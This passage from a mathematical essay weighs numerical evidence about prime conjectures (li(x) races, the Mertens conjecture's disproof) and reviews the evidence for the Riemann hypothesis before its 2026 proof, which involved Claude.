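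The calculation assigns each wave an independent random phase and computes how often the total exceeds 1. A normal distribution with the same standard deviation would give about 1.6 × 10⁻⁶, which is six times too high. Extreme totals are rarer than under a normal distribution because no wave can exceed its own amplitude.

*Primes in prime number races* (Lichtman, Martin and Pomerance, 2019) notes that Rubinstein and Sarnak needed two assumptions to apply this to the primes. One was the Riemann hypothesis. The other was the linear independence hypothesis, that a whole-number combination of the heights γ₁, γ₂, γ₃ and so on equals zero only if all its coefficients are zero. Without it, the wheels might not be independent. If γ₂ were 2γ₁, for example, the second wave would be at zero whenever the first was at its peak, so the two could never peak together.

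Bhattacharya, Martin and Simpson (2025), in *Correlations of error terms for weighted prime counting functions*, distinguish what follows from each assumption. The Riemann hypothesis alone implies that the scaled difference has a limiting distribution, so this part is now a theorem. Rubinstein, who began the work as a Princeton undergraduate, was among the first to check the proof that made this part a theorem, in November 2026.

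The figure of 2.6 × 10⁻⁷ still depends on linear independence, which nobody has proved. Granville and Martin say it would be "shocking" if it failed. But mathematicians know the heights of the zeros only to limited accuracy, which cannot rule out an exact relation with very large coefficients. To bound the first reversal in other races, Bailleul and colleagues must also assume that such combinations of the heights stay a definite distance from zero.

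### When late failure is the normal case

Several other claims about primes have the same structure, a constant bias plus waves. Among the primes up to a given number, those of the form 3n + 2 nearly always outnumber those of the form 3n + 1, and those of the form 4n + 3 nearly always outnumber those of the form 4n + 1. The bias again comes from the squares of primes, because the squares of all primes greater than 3 have the forms 3n + 1 and 4n + 1. The waves come from the zeros of functions similar to zeta. The lowest of these zeros are nearer the real line than zeta's, so their waves have larger amplitudes.

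Another case is the sum of 1/p over the primes p up to x, which is approximately log log x + 0.2615. Bhattacharya and colleagues report that every computed value is above this estimate. The error depends on the same waves as the error in li(x), but for the sum to fall below the estimate, the waves must peak in the opposite direction.

| Claim | Fewest waves that could break it | Logarithmic share of failures | First failure |
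|---|---|---|---|
| Primes 4n + 1 never lead primes 4n + 3 | 6 | 0.41% | 26,861 |
| Primes 3n + 1 never lead primes 3n + 2 | 9 | 0.10% | 608,981,813,029 |
| The sum of 1/p stays above its estimate | 21 | 0.000026% | probably near 1.9 × 10²¹⁵ |
| π(x) never exceeds li(x) | 21 | 0.000026% | probably near 1.4 × 10³¹⁶ |

Carter Bays and Richard Hudson found the second of these failures on Christmas Day 1976. A search to 10¹⁹ refutes only two of the four claims, although all four are false. These famous examples are not a fair sample of conjectures, but they show that S(N), the chance that a false claim survives a search up to N, can be large even when N is enormous.

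There is some direct evidence that the waves predict late failures correctly. Bays and Hudson used them to forecast that primes of the form 4n + 1 would next take the lead at about 1.4898 × 10¹². In a later count, the lead changed at 1,488,478,427,089, about 0.1 per cent earlier than forecast.

General rules about how late a failure comes are less reliable. Daniel Fiorilli conjectured one for certain values of q with many prime factors. It concerned races between two groups of primes, those that leave a square remainder when divided by q and those that do not. Bailleul and colleagues disproved it by constructing values of q for which all the small primes fall in the same group. The other group cannot take the lead until its first prime appears, and their construction can delay that for much longer than the rule allows.

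The waves' regularity in log x allows a rough estimate of S(N) for li(x). Suppose the first reversal is equally likely to begin in any unit of log x, with an average wait of 728, the value of log x at the known reversal. Then S(N) is e^(−log N/728), so Gauss's check up to 3,000,000 would miss the reversal 98 per cent of the time, and Büthe's up to 10¹⁹ would miss it 94 per cent of the time. Someone who began with a credence of 0.5 in li(x) > π(x) should have raised it to 0.505 after Gauss's search and 0.515 after Büthe's.

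An average based on one reversal could easily be wrong. If the true average wait were ten times shorter, Büthe's search would justify a credence of 0.65, still far below the confidence that 10¹⁹ cases without an exception seem to justify. With the longer average wait, a search a thousand times as long, to 10²², would raise the credence from 0.515 to 0.517.

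## The Mertens conjecture: when theory contradicted the data

Littlewood's proof settled the question about li(x) immediately. Theoretical reasons to doubt the Mertens conjecture, however, appeared about forty years before it was disproved. In the meantime, mathematicians had to weigh those reasons against billions of checked cases without an exception.

### A running total of signs

The Möbius function μ(n) is 0 if the square of a prime divides n. Otherwise it is 1 when n has an even number of prime factors and −1 when n has an odd number. The Mertens function M(x) is the sum of μ(n) for n from 1 to x.

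| n | Prime factors | μ(n) | M(n) | √n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | −1 | 0 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 3 | −1 | −1 | 1.73 |
| 4 | 2 × 2 | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | −1 | −2 | 2.24 |
| 6 | 2 × 3 | 1 | −1 | 2.45 |
| 7 | 7 | −1 | −2 | 2.65 |
| 8 | 2 × 2 × 2 | 0 | −2 | 2.83 |
| 9 | 3 × 3 | 0 | −2 | 3 |
| 10 | 2 × 5 | 1 | −1 | 3.16 |

The Mertens conjecture is that |M(x)| is less than √x for every x above 1. The largest ratio of |M(x)| to √x that any computation has found in this range is 0.89, at x = 5.

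The conjecture attracted attention because it implies the Riemann hypothesis. Turning Euler's product for the zeta function upside down gives

1/ζ(s) = (1 − 1/2ˢ)(1 − 1/3ˢ)(1 − 1/5ˢ)… = 1 − 1/2ˢ − 1/3ˢ − 1/5ˢ + 1/6ˢ − …

where the coefficient of 1/nˢ is μ(n). The sum also equals s times the integral of M(x)/x^(s+1) from 1 to infinity. If |M(x)| never exceeds some fixed multiple of √x, this integral is finite whenever the real part of s is above 1/2, so ζ(s) cannot be zero there. The Riemann hypothesis itself is equivalent to something weaker, that |M(x)| eventually stays below x^(1/2 + ε) for every positive ε, however small.

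### A century of checks

In 1885 Thomas Stieltjes told Charles Hermite that he could prove that M(x)/√x stays between two fixed limits, probably +1 and −1. Odlyzko and te Riele write in *Disproof of the Mertens Conjecture* that many mathematicians knew of this claim. When Hadamard proved the prime number theorem, he suggested his results might still be of interest because his proofs were simpler than Stieltjes's. Stieltjes never published a proof, and his papers contained only a table of about 1,400 values of M(x).

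In 1897, Franz Mertens published a 50-page table up to 10,000 and, citing induction, called the inequality "very probable". Te Riele (1985) points out in *Some Historical and other Notes about the Mertens Conjecture* that by induction Mertens meant inference from the cases in his table. Mertens concluded that the Riemann hypothesis was very probable too.

R. D. von Sterneck went further, computing selected values of M(x) for x up to five million. He proposed that |M(x)| is less than ½√x for every x above 200, and called this an "extremely probable number-theoretic law". In the 1970s, Henri Cohen and François Dress found that this bound first fails at x = 7,725,038,629, where M(x) is 43,947. Te Riele (2015) reports in *The Mertens conjecture* that nine of the 16 values in one of von Sterneck's tables were wrong.

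Cohen and Dress checked every x up to 7.8 billion. Hurst (2016), in *Computations of the Mertens Function and Improved Bounds on the Mertens Conjecture*, reached 10¹⁶ after seven and a half months of computing. For x between 200 and 10¹⁶, M(x)/√x stays between −0.525 and 0.571. It reaches 0.571 at x = 7,766,842,813, and searching more than a million times as far found no higher value.

An identity also lets one calculate M(x) for a single large x without finding all the earlier values. If one divides x by each whole number from 1 to x, rounds each result down and adds up M at the rounded values, the total is always 1. For x = 10, this gives M(10) + M(5) + M(3) + 2M(2) + 5M(1) = −1 − 2 − 1 + 0 + 5 = 1. In *Practical Computations of the Mertens Function*, Hurst (2026) used a refined version to find that M(10²⁵) is −258,560,632,948, only 0.08 times √x in size. The calculation took 34.6 days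 and needed a full list of values only up to about 1.4 × 10¹⁶.

### The coin-flip model

In 1931 the French mathematician Arnaud Denjoy argued for the Riemann hypothesis by treating the nonzero values of μ(n) as fair coin flips. About 61 per cent of whole numbers (exactly 6/π²) have a nonzero value, so there are about 0.61x flips up to x, and their total typically has a size of about √(0.61x), or 0.78√x. With probability 1, the size of such a total eventually stays below x^(1/2 + ε) for every positive ε, which is what the Riemann hypothesis requires of M(x).

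The same model refutes the Mertens conjecture. By the law of the iterated logarithm, a theorem about sums of random steps, the largest swings of such a total follow the curve

√(12/π²) · √(x log log x) ≈ 1.10 √(x log log x)

The total comes arbitrarily close to this curve infinitely often, both above and below zero. Because log log x grows without limit, the total also passes every fixed multiple of √x, including √x itself, infinitely often. In 1968 I. J. Good and R. F. Churchhouse conjectured that the actual M(x) has swings of exactly this size.

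At x = 10¹⁶ the curve is at about 2.1√x, and that coefficient is nearly four times the largest |M(x)|/√x in Hurst's data. This alone is not decisive, because a random total rarely comes near the curve. But a random total would be outside ±√x about a fifth of the time, whereas the real M(x) stays within those bounds from x = 1 to 10¹⁶. By a rough calculation, a coin-flip total that is within the bounds at x = 200 has only about one chance in 16 million of staying within them up to 10¹⁶. The coin-flip model therefore fluctuates far too much to describe M(x) over this range.

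One reason for this is that the signs are not independent. Doubling an odd number adds one prime factor, so μ(2m) = −μ(m) whenever m is odd. For example, μ(15) = 1 and μ(30) = −1. The identity Hurst used also constrains the signs, and coin flips would not satisfy it.

The zeta zeros give a better description. M(x)/√x is a sum of waves in log x, like those in the formula for π(x), but with no constant term and with amplitudes that also depend on how steeply the zeta function changes at each zero. The first three amplitudes are 0.178, 0.084 and 0.058. Odlyzko and te Riele estimated numerically that the waves together have a typical size of about 0.17, less than a quarter of the coin-flip figure. An exception to the Mertens conjecture therefore requires a swing nearly six times the typical size, instead of 1.3 times as in the coin-flip model.

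This description fits the data closely. Hurst added up the first five million waves at each power of ten from 10¹⁶ to 10²⁵, and the result was never off by more than 0.0005√x.

The waves also suggest much slower growth than coin flips do. In *The distribution of the summatory function of the Möbius function*, Ng studied how the values of M(x)/√x are distributed, assuming the Riemann hypothesis and a conjecture about the steepness of the zeta function at its zeros. He conjectured that the peaks of |M(x)|/√x grow like (log log log x)^(5/4). Ng attributes this conjecture to Steven Gonek, according to Kim and Nguyen's *On counterexamples to the Mertens conjecture* (2025). This growth has no upper limit, so the Mertens conjecture would still fail.

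Mathematicians can prove only much weaker results. The best upper bound in *Oscillation of partial sums of the Möbius function* (2026) is Kannan Soundararajan's, which is √x multiplied by e^(√(log x) · (log log x)¹⁴). He derived it from the Riemann hypothesis, and it is useless for numbers that a computer can reach.

### Ingham's argument

In 1942 the British number theorist A. E. Ingham found a strong reason to doubt both the Mertens conjecture and Pólya's. An infinite sum of waves is hard to control, so he took a weighted average of M(x)/√x over a range of log x. This removes the waves above a chosen frequency and shrinks the rest. Ingham proved that M(x)/√x comes arbitrarily close, infinitely often, to every value that the remaining finite sum takes. A single point where the finite sum is above 1 or below −1 would therefore refute the Mertens conjecture.

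The amplitudes of the waves add up to infinity, so the sum of the waves could pass any limit if enough of them peaked together. Dirichlet's theorem, which is enough for li(x), does not guarantee that they will, because it brings the waves back close to their starting positions, and the waves for M(x) start at different points in their cycles. A theorem of Leopold Kronecker does guarantee it if the heights of the zeros satisfy no exact whole-number relation, an assumption called the linear independence hypothesis.

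The Mertens conjecture, like any weaker version such as |M(x)| < 100√x, therefore requires infinitely many such relations. Nobody could think of a reason for them to exist. In 1971 Paul Bateman and colleagues showed that some of them would have to be very simple, with every coefficient equal to 0, 1 or −1 except perhaps a single 2 or −2. They tried combinations of the first few heights and found no sign of such a relation. Odlyzko and te Riele report that most experts concluded from Ingham's result that the conjecture was probably false.

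An argument about waves had already disproved von Sterneck's stronger conjecture in 1960, before anyone had found a counterexample. M(x) jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 1, and only the waves can produce the jump, so their sum must be at least 1/2 in size on one side of it. The waves return close to the same positions infinitely often, so M(x)/√x must come close to that size at arbitrarily large x. With a little more calculation, Wolfgang Jurkat showed that M(x)/√x comes arbitrarily close to −0.5054 or goes below it, infinitely often.

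### Lining up seventy waves

Refuting the Mertens conjecture itself required finding a value of log x at which many waves were near their peaks together. Jurkat and Alexander Peyerimhoff reached 0.779 in 1976 with a programmable desk calculator. Te Riele then reached 0.860 after several hundred hours of computation on a fast computer. He concluded that this method was unlikely to produce a disproof on the machines of the time.

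If the waves from the 54 zeros with the largest amplitudes among the first 400 all peaked together, their sum would just exceed 1. With the top 70, it would reach 1.08. A random value of log x has a one in ten chance of putting a given wave within a twentieth of a cycle of its peak. The chance of doing this for all 70 waves at once is one in 10⁷⁰, so trying values one by one was hopeless.

Odlyzko and te Riele turned the search into a problem about lattices. A lattice is the set of all points formed by adding whole-number multiples of fixed vectors, like the corners of an endless grid. Each relevant point in their lattice represented a candidate value of log x and a count of completed cycles for each wave. Seventy of its coordinates measured how far the waves were from their peaks, with more weight given to larger waves. If those coordinates were all close to zero, all 70 waves would be near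 their peaks at that value of log x.

Finding the shortest vector in a lattice is very hard, but in 1982 Arjen Lenstra, Hendrik Lenstra and László Lovász published an algorithm, now called LLL, that quickly finds fairly short ones. Nobody could guarantee that it would find a vector short enough for this purpose. Odlyzko and te Riele first computed 2,000 zeros to more than 100 decimal places, which took 40 hours, and then ran LLL for about 10 hours on a Cray-1 supercomputer. The finite sum came to 1.061 at one candidate and −1.009 at another. Ingham's theorem then implies that M(x)/√x exceeds 1.06 at some arbitrarily large values of x and falls below −1.009 at others.

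The disproof gives no x at which the conjecture fails. An exception probably exists near the second candidate, but log x there is about 3.2 × 10⁶⁴, so x has more than 10⁶⁴ digits. Even the fastest known methods for computing M(x) take a number of steps that grows like a power of x, so they cannot check a number this large.

Later searches pushed the proven extremes further apart.

| Year | Found by | M(x)/√x exceeds or comes close to | M(x)/√x falls below or comes close to |
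|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | Jurkat and Peyerimhoff | 0.779 | −0.638 |
| 1979 | te Riele | 0.860 | −0.843 |
| 1985 | Odlyzko and te Riele | 1.06 | −1.009 |
| 2006 | Kotnik and te Riele | 1.218 | −1.229 |
| 2015 | Best and Trudgian | 1.638 | −1.638 |
| 2016 | Hurst | 1.826 | −1.838 |

Odlyzko and te Riele had found large positive values easier to produce than large negative ones, and wondered whether relations among the zeros were responsible. The later records are almost symmetrical, so the imbalance was probably chance. Darcy Best and Timothy Trudgian tested for such relations directly, using the LLL algorithm to rule out every relation among 500 heights with coefficients up to 4,976. Their result gives a second disproof of the Mertens conjecture.

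### Where the first counterexample lies

Pintz's *An effective disproof of the Mertens conjecture* (1987) showed how an alignment of waves gives an upper bound on the first exception. If a certain damped sum of waves exceeds 1 in absolute value by a tiny margin when log x = y, the conjecture fails somewhere below e^(y + √y). People have since lowered the bound by finding smaller values of y that meet this condition.

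| Year | Found by | First exception is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | Pintz, with te Riele's calculation | exp(3.21 × 10⁶⁴) |
| 2006 | Kotnik and te Riele | exp(1.59 × 10⁴⁰) |
| 2013 | Saouter and te Riele | exp(1.004 × 10³³) |
| 2023 | Kim and Rozmarynowycz | exp(1.017 × 10²⁹) |
| 2025 | Kim and Nguyen | exp(1.96 × 10¹⁹) |

The last two improvements used much better lattice algorithms, which cryptographers had developed to test new codes. Kim and Rozmarynowycz, in *A new upper bound on the smallest counterexample to the Mertens conjecture* (2023), replaced LLL with a stronger algorithm and ran it on a laptop. Kim and Nguyen listed thousands of lattice points near the target instead of looking for a single good one, and found their best value in about half a day on one processor core. Their bound still has 8.5 billion billion digits, and nobody knows of an exception between 10¹⁶ and that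 bound.

Predictions of the first exception based on the data have been inaccurate. Tadej Kotnik and Jan van de Lune fitted the observed peaks of |M(x)|/√x to the formula ½√(log log log x) and predicted an exception near exp(5.15 × 10²³). Kim and Nguyen proved an upper bound that puts the first exception much earlier.

The peaks are a poor guide because very different growth laws look alike over the range that computers can search. Three proposed laws, each fitted to the record of 0.571 near 7.8 billion, give very different estimates of where the peaks would reach 1. If the peaks grow like the square root of log log log x, they should reach 1 at a number with about 100 trillion digits. If they grow like log log log x, as Jerzy Kaczorowski proposed, the number has about 690 digits. If they grow like log log log x raised to the power 5/4, as Gonek and Ng proposed, it has about 170. None of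 these is a serious forecast, but no feasible search could distinguish the three laws.

### What to believe before the disproof

In the summer of 1983, a mathematician who knew the literature could still be uncertain about the Mertens conjecture, because it had held in all 7.8 billion cases checked but Ingham's argument gave reason to doubt it. Te Riele announced the disproof to Odlyzko by email on 18 October.

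Suppose someone began with a credence of 1/2 in the conjecture and thought that, if it were false, M(x) would behave like a running total of coin flips. A running total within the bounds at 200 has about one chance in 8 of staying within them up to 10,000, and about one in 10,000 of staying within them up to 7.8 billion. Mertens's table would then have justified a credence of 0.89, which fits his words "very probable", and Cohen and Dress's search would have justified 0.9999.

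If M(x) is a sum of waves with no relations among them, a clean result from the same search should have barely changed the credence. The sum has a typical size of 0.17, so a normal distribution would put it outside ±1 for only about four parts in a billion of the logarithmic scale. The range from 200 to 7.8 billion covers 17 units of log x. The search was therefore very unlikely to find an exception, and S(N) was practically 1.

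Anyone who believed the Mertens conjecture had to accept the formula that expresses the Mertens function as a sum of waves, and could not treat the function as a series of coin flips instead. The conjecture implies both the Riemann hypothesis and that the zeta function has no repeated zeros, and Edward Titchmarsh had proved the formula from those two assumptions. Ingham had shown that the conjecture also requires linear relations with integer coefficients among the imaginary parts of the zeros. Confidence in the conjecture therefore could not reasonably exceed confidence in these relations. The checked cases hardly supported the relations, because the search would have found no counterexample even if they did not hold.

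The checked range was also provably unrepresentative. Te Riele had shown in 1979 that M(x)/√x gets as high as 0.860, or arbitrarily close to it, at arbitrarily large x. In the tables, the ratio never exceeded 0.571 for x above 200.

A credence of 0.05 or less would have been reasonable. The exact figure is a matter of judgement, since nobody could measure how likely the relations were, but a credence near 1 would have meant ignoring what the conjecture implied. On the logarithmic score, a credence of 0.05 in the conjecture scores −0.05, and a credence of 0.9999 scores −9.2.

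The disproof also removed Mertens's reason for calling the Riemann hypothesis very probable. Few experts still relied on that reason by 1983, so losing it should have made little difference. Someone who gave the Riemann hypothesis a credence of 0.9 and the Mertens conjecture 0.05 should have lowered their credence in the Riemann hypothesis only to 0.895.

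## The Riemann hypothesis: evidence before the proof of 2026

Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's AI model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026. Mathematicians had long been fairly confident that it was true, and by then they had better evidence for it than there had been for Mertens's conjecture, which turned out to be false. They had checked trillions of zeros, proved a version of the hypothesis for a different kind of zeta function, and found several less direct pieces of evidence.

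### Counting zeros without missing one

A computer works with rounded numbers, so it cannot show directly that the zeta function is exactly 0 at a point on the line, but it can prove that a zero exists on the line by checking two signs. For each real number t there is a real number Z(t) that has the same size as ζ(1/2 + it) and varies smoothly with t. Z(t) is negative at t = 14 and positive at t = 15, so it must be 0 somewhere in between, and the zeta function must be 0 at the corresponding point on the line. This is the first zero, at height 14.135.

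Counting sign changes would miss any zeros off the line, so one also needs the total number of zeros. Farmer (2022), in *Currently there are no reasons to doubt the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives the standard formula for the number up to height T, which is

N(T) = (T/2π) · log(T/2πe) + 7/8 + S(T) + a very small correction

S(T), which is unrelated to the late-failure probability S(N), fluctuates around 0. At T = 100, the terms before S(T) add up to 29.002, and Z changes sign 29 times between 0 and 100. Since zeros off the line come in pairs, even one would bring the total to 31 and require S(100) to be about 2.

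In 1953 Alan Turing found a practical way to check that a program has not missed any zeros. If a program misses two zeros, its count is two short above them, so the values of S(T) computed from that count are too low by 2 and average about −2. Turing proved a limit on how far the true average of S(T) over a long stretch can be from 0. If the computed values average close enough to 0 over a long enough stretch, the program has missed no zeros below that stretch.

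A calculation of this kind proves the hypothesis up to the height it reaches. Riemann calculated three zeros, possibly four or five. In 2021 David Platt and Timothy Trudgian reached a height of 3 × 10¹². *Reflections on the Millennium Problems* (Trefethen, 2026) gives the number of zeros on the line up to that height as 12,363,153,437,138.

Trefethen also considers how an exception above the verified range would have affected the primes. Higher zeros produce smaller waves, so a zero with real part 3/4 just above that range would change the number of primes up to 10¹⁸ by less than one. Its wave would not stand out from the others until x was around 10⁴⁶. No table of primes could have revealed such a zero, so the close agreement between π(x) and li(x) added nothing to the check of the zeros. Trefethen rejects the idea that this check made the hypothesis "99.9999999999% proved."

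### What twelve trillion zeros were worth

If one zero in a billion were off the line, about 12,000 of those checked should have been. The search therefore practically ruled out a constant failure rate of that size. It gave much weaker evidence under the assumptions used earlier for Goldbach's conjecture, where the late-failure probability falls more slowly. A prior of 1/2 rises to 0.93 if that probability is 1/log₁₀ N, where N is the number of zeros checked, and to only 0.68 with the iterated logarithm.

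Nobody had a good way to choose between these assumptions. Farmer complains that people who doubted the hypothesis never offered a conjecture about the height at which it would fail, how often zeros would lie off the line, or how far off they would be.

The slow growth of S(T) was the best reason to fear that the first counterexample lay at a very great height. Atle Selberg proved that the typical size of S(T) at height T is about √(½ log log T)/π, which is only 0.41 at 3 × 10¹². Andrew Odlyzko, who helped disprove the Mertens conjecture, warned that the zeta function's true behavior would probably not appear until S(T) was routinely above 100. The typical size reaches 1 only at heights with about 160 million digits, and it reaches 100 only at heights whose number of digits is itself a number with about 85,700 digits. According to Farmer, the largest value anyone has calculated is 3.345,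 near a height of 7.8 × 10²⁷.

One pattern among the early zeros misled people in this way. Z(t) is approximately a sum of about √(t/2π) waves. At small heights the first wave is so dominant that exactly one zero lies between each of its peaks or troughs and the next. Jørgen Gram noticed this pattern, now called Gram's law, for the first 15 zeros, and J. I. Hutchinson found that it holds for the first 126. Up to the 126th zero the sum has at most six waves, but at the verified height it has about 690,000. Mathematicians have proved that Gram's law fails for a positive proportion of these intervals between peaks and troughs.

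Farmer agrees that the computed range is tiny compared with the heights that matter. That objection weakens the computational evidence for the hypothesis, but it isn't evidence against the hypothesis, because every computed zero is on the critical line. Someone persuaded by Odlyzko's warning should have largely set aside the twelve trillion zeros and based their credence on the other evidence.

### The version for finite fields

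The best of the other evidence came from equations over finite fields. One example is y² = x³ + x + 1, where x and y run from 0 to 4 and the two sides count as equal if they leave the same remainder after division by 5. If x = 2, the right side is 11, which leaves remainder 1. Since 1² and 4² also leave remainder 1, y can be 1 or 4. Eight pairs satisfy the equation. Mathematicians always include one extra point "at infinity", so the curve has nine points, three more than the average of 5 + 1 = 6 for such curves.

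A curve of this kind has its own zeta function, which also has a product formula and a symmetry about the line through 1/2. For this curve, its zeros are the solutions of

1 + 3u + 5u² = 0, where u = 5⁻ˢ

The coefficient 3 is the number of extra points. The equation's two solutions for u are complex conjugates with product 1/5. Each therefore has absolute value 1/√5, so s has real part exactly 1/2.

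If the curve had eleven points, the coefficient would be 5 and the zeros would have real parts of about 0.2 and 0.8. The hypothesis for these curves is therefore a limit on how far the number of points can be from the average. For a prime p, the difference can be at most 2√p, which is 4.47 when p = 5.

Helmut Hasse proved this limit for curves like this one in the 1930s. André Weil proved the corresponding statement for all curves over finite fields in the 1940s, and in 1974 Pierre Deligne extended it to systems of equations in any number of variables.

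According to Pólya's rule of analogy, these theorems made the original hypothesis more credible to the extent that both might be true for the same reason. One could reasonably doubt that they shared a reason, because Weil's proofs used the geometry of curves, and nobody knew what should take its place for whole numbers.

A common reason did exist, because Alpöge's proof descends from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof for curves, which was later and more elementary. Stepanov constructed a function that is zero many times over at each point of the curve. The function's degree limits how many zeros it can have, and therefore how many points the curve can have. It was hard to do the same for whole numbers, because being zero "many times over" is defined using derivatives, which whole numbers do not have in the ordinary sense.

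### How many zeros must lie on the line

Mathematicians had also proved partial results about the zeros at all heights. G. H. Hardy showed in 1914 that infinitely many zeros are on the critical line, and Selberg showed in 1942 that a positive proportion of them are. By early 2026 the proven proportion was about 41.6 per cent.

In August the proven minimum share of zeros on the critical line rose to 67.2 per cent. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how an employee who was not a mathematician asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. Its first 650 ideas failed. In a second session, about 60 copies of the model worked for a day and a half and found the new bound by combining recent work by four mathematicians with a 2000 paper by Bombieri. The argument uses a quadratic form in which zeros on the line correspond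 to positive directions and zeros off it to negative ones. An inequality involving two averages of the form then gives the minimum share.

The proof that at least 67.2 per cent of the zeros are on the critical line was a large advance in mathematics but weak evidence for the hypothesis. If the hypothesis had been false, the exceptions would probably have been rare, and the bound would still have been true. Harald Bohr and Edmund Landau had already shown in 1914 that all but a vanishing share of the zeros are within any fixed distance of the line, however small.

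Even a proof that 100 per cent of zeta's zeros are on the line would not have been enough to establish the Riemann hypothesis. Farmer describes a theorem of Bombieri and Dennis Hejhal about the sum of two functions that resemble zeta, have the same symmetry and satisfy their own Riemann hypotheses. Under some technical conditions, 100 per cent of the sum's zeros are on the line, in the sense that the share of exceptions tends to zero, but exceptions can exist. In 1936 Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn constructed a sum of this kind with infinitely many zeros off the line, one of them at a height of only 85.7.

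Their function has zeta's symmetry but no product over the primes, so it showed that symmetry alone does not imply the hypothesis. It was also mildly reassuring to those who worried that a first exception might come very late, because the function is much like zeta and has an exception among its first fifty or so zeros. A single example is weak evidence about S(N), but it was stronger than any the sceptics had offered.

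### Zeros and random matrices

In 1973 Hugh Montgomery studied the distances between zeros, assuming the Riemann hypothesis. He conjectured that pairs of zeros a distance of u average gaps apart occur with relative frequency

1 − (sin(πu)/(πu))²

where 1 is the frequency for points scattered at random. At u = 0.1 the formula gives 0.03, so pairs this close should be about thirty times rarer than among random points. The physicist Freeman Dyson recognised the formula from his own field, where it describes the eigenvalues of large random matrices. Odlyzko later computed zeros at great heights, and their gaps matched the random-matrix predictions closely.

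Farmer shows how specific this match is by comparing the zeros with three kinds of random points on a circle. In each kind, the probability of an arrangement is proportional to the product of the distances between all pairs of points, raised to a power of 1, 2 or 4. A power of 2, which corresponds to the eigenvalues of random unitary matrices, gives the right spacing. A power of 1 puts too many points close together, and a power of 4 spaces them too evenly.

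The eigenvalues of a unitary matrix lie on a circle. If the zeta zeros were the eigenvalues of some similar object, they would all have to lie on the critical line, which would explain why the hypothesis is true. The match with random matrices made it more believable that such an object existed, though nobody had found one.

However, this match was weaker evidence than the match between Goldbach counts and the random model of the primes. The random model predicts that Goldbach's conjecture has no large counterexamples, but the matrix model does not predict the Riemann hypothesis, because its points lie on the circle by construction. Farmer chose models with this property because every computed zero is on the line. The gaps Odlyzko measured would look the same even if a pair of zeros lay off the line at a much greater height.

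### Theorems that assumed the hypothesis

For more than a century, mathematicians had proved theorems that assume the Riemann hypothesis or its generalization, without reaching a contradiction. But a consequence that turned out to be true supported the hypothesis only if that consequence might have been false had the hypothesis been false.

Some consequences of the Riemann hypothesis or its generalized form are not evidence for it, because they also follow if it is false. Gauss conjectured that the class number, which counts the essentially different quadratic expressions with a given negative discriminant, grows without limit as the discriminant becomes more negative. Erich Hecke derived this from the generalized Riemann hypothesis, and in 1934 Heilbronn derived it from the assumption that the generalized hypothesis is false. The conjecture is therefore true in either case. Littlewood also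 proved that π(x) overtakes li(x) by deriving it first from the Riemann hypothesis and then from its negation.

Other consequences needed only a weaker assumption. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI announced an AI proof of the "quasi-Riemann hypothesis", that all the nontrivial zeros have real part below some fixed number less than 1. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that the number theorist Maksym Radziwiłł thinks the vast majority of the full hypothesis's consequences follow from this version. If so, confirming those consequences could never have given much evidence that the zeros lie on the line rather than just near it.

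The Riemann hypothesis implies the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, so the proof of the weaker statement should have raised confidence in the full one in the weeks before 20 November. Someone with a credence of 0.9 in the full hypothesis, who thought the weaker one had an even chance of being true if the full one was false, should have moved to about 0.95.

Denjoy's coin-flip model also gave the hypothesis some support, though it describes the real M(x) badly.

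### Reasons for doubt

A few mathematicians thought the hypothesis was false. Littlewood wrote in 1962 that he believed it was false and could imagine no reason why it should be true. His own theorem about li(x) had given him good cause to distrust numerical evidence about primes. But having no known reason to think the hypothesis true justifies a middling credence rather than a low one. Farmer similarly starts from the idea that without a plan for a proof, one might neither believe nor disbelieve the hypothesis. Weil's theorem had also given at least one hint of a reason by 1962.

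Ivić made the fullest case against the hypothesis in *On some reasons for doubting the Riemann hypothesis*. He accepted that most mathematicians believed it "for several valid reasons" but thought that someone should also set out the arguments against it. Farmer replies to his four arguments and to a fifth by Philippe Blanc.

One argument against the hypothesis is that some zeros are unusually close together. In 1956 D. H. Lehmer found that the gap between the 6,709th and 6,710th zeros is less than 0.054 of the average gap. Z(t) barely crosses the axis between them, and subtracting 0.004 from Z(t) removes the crossing and moves the two zeros off the line. Such near misses seemed to suggest that somewhere higher up Z(t) would turn back before reaching the axis, and the hypothesis would fail.

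Farmer answers that random unitary matrices can also have eigenvalues arbitrarily close together, even though their eigenvalues always lie on the unit circle. Lehmer had computed 15,000 zeros, and random-matrix theory predicts two or three gaps that small among that many zeros. Close pairs were therefore expected if the hypothesis was true, so finding them was not evidence against it.

Farmer thinks the apparent link between large values of the zeta function and wide gaps between its zeros is an accident of the heights that computers can reach. Near a height of 3.9 × 10³¹, for example, Z(t) reaches about 16,244 in a gap nearly six times the average, which could suggest that a still larger peak would push the neighbouring zeros off the line. Much higher up, the function's size depends mainly on the combined effect of many distant zeros, which makes whole runs of peaks large or small together.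 A typical large value there does not need a wide gap, so wide gaps are not especially likely places for an exception to the hypothesis.

A theorem that Brad Rodgers and Terence Tao proved in 2018 seemed more worrying. It concerns a family of functions that begins with one closely related to zeta and changes with a parameter t, the way heat spreads along a rod. When t is large enough, all the zeros are on the line. The de Bruijn–Newman constant Λ is the smallest t for which this is true. The original function is the one at t = 0, so the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to Λ ≤ 0. Rodgers and Tao proved that Λ ≥ 0.

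The hypothesis could therefore be true only if Λ was exactly 0. Lowering t below 0 by any amount would move some zeros off the line. Farmer calls this "just a fact one has to live with" and denies that it counts for or against the hypothesis.

Rodgers and Tao proved that the de Bruijn–Newman constant Λ is not negative. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to Λ ≤ 0, so their theorem excluded only cases in which the hypothesis would have been true. Someone with a credence of 0.9 in the hypothesis, who thought Λ had a 10 per cent chance of being negative if the hypothesis was true, should have lowered that credence to 0.89. But most experts already expected Λ to be 0 if the hypothesis was true, because earlier computations had shown that it could not be below about −10⁻¹¹. The theorem therefore gave them almost no reason to change their credence. Alpöge's proof now settles that Λ = 0.

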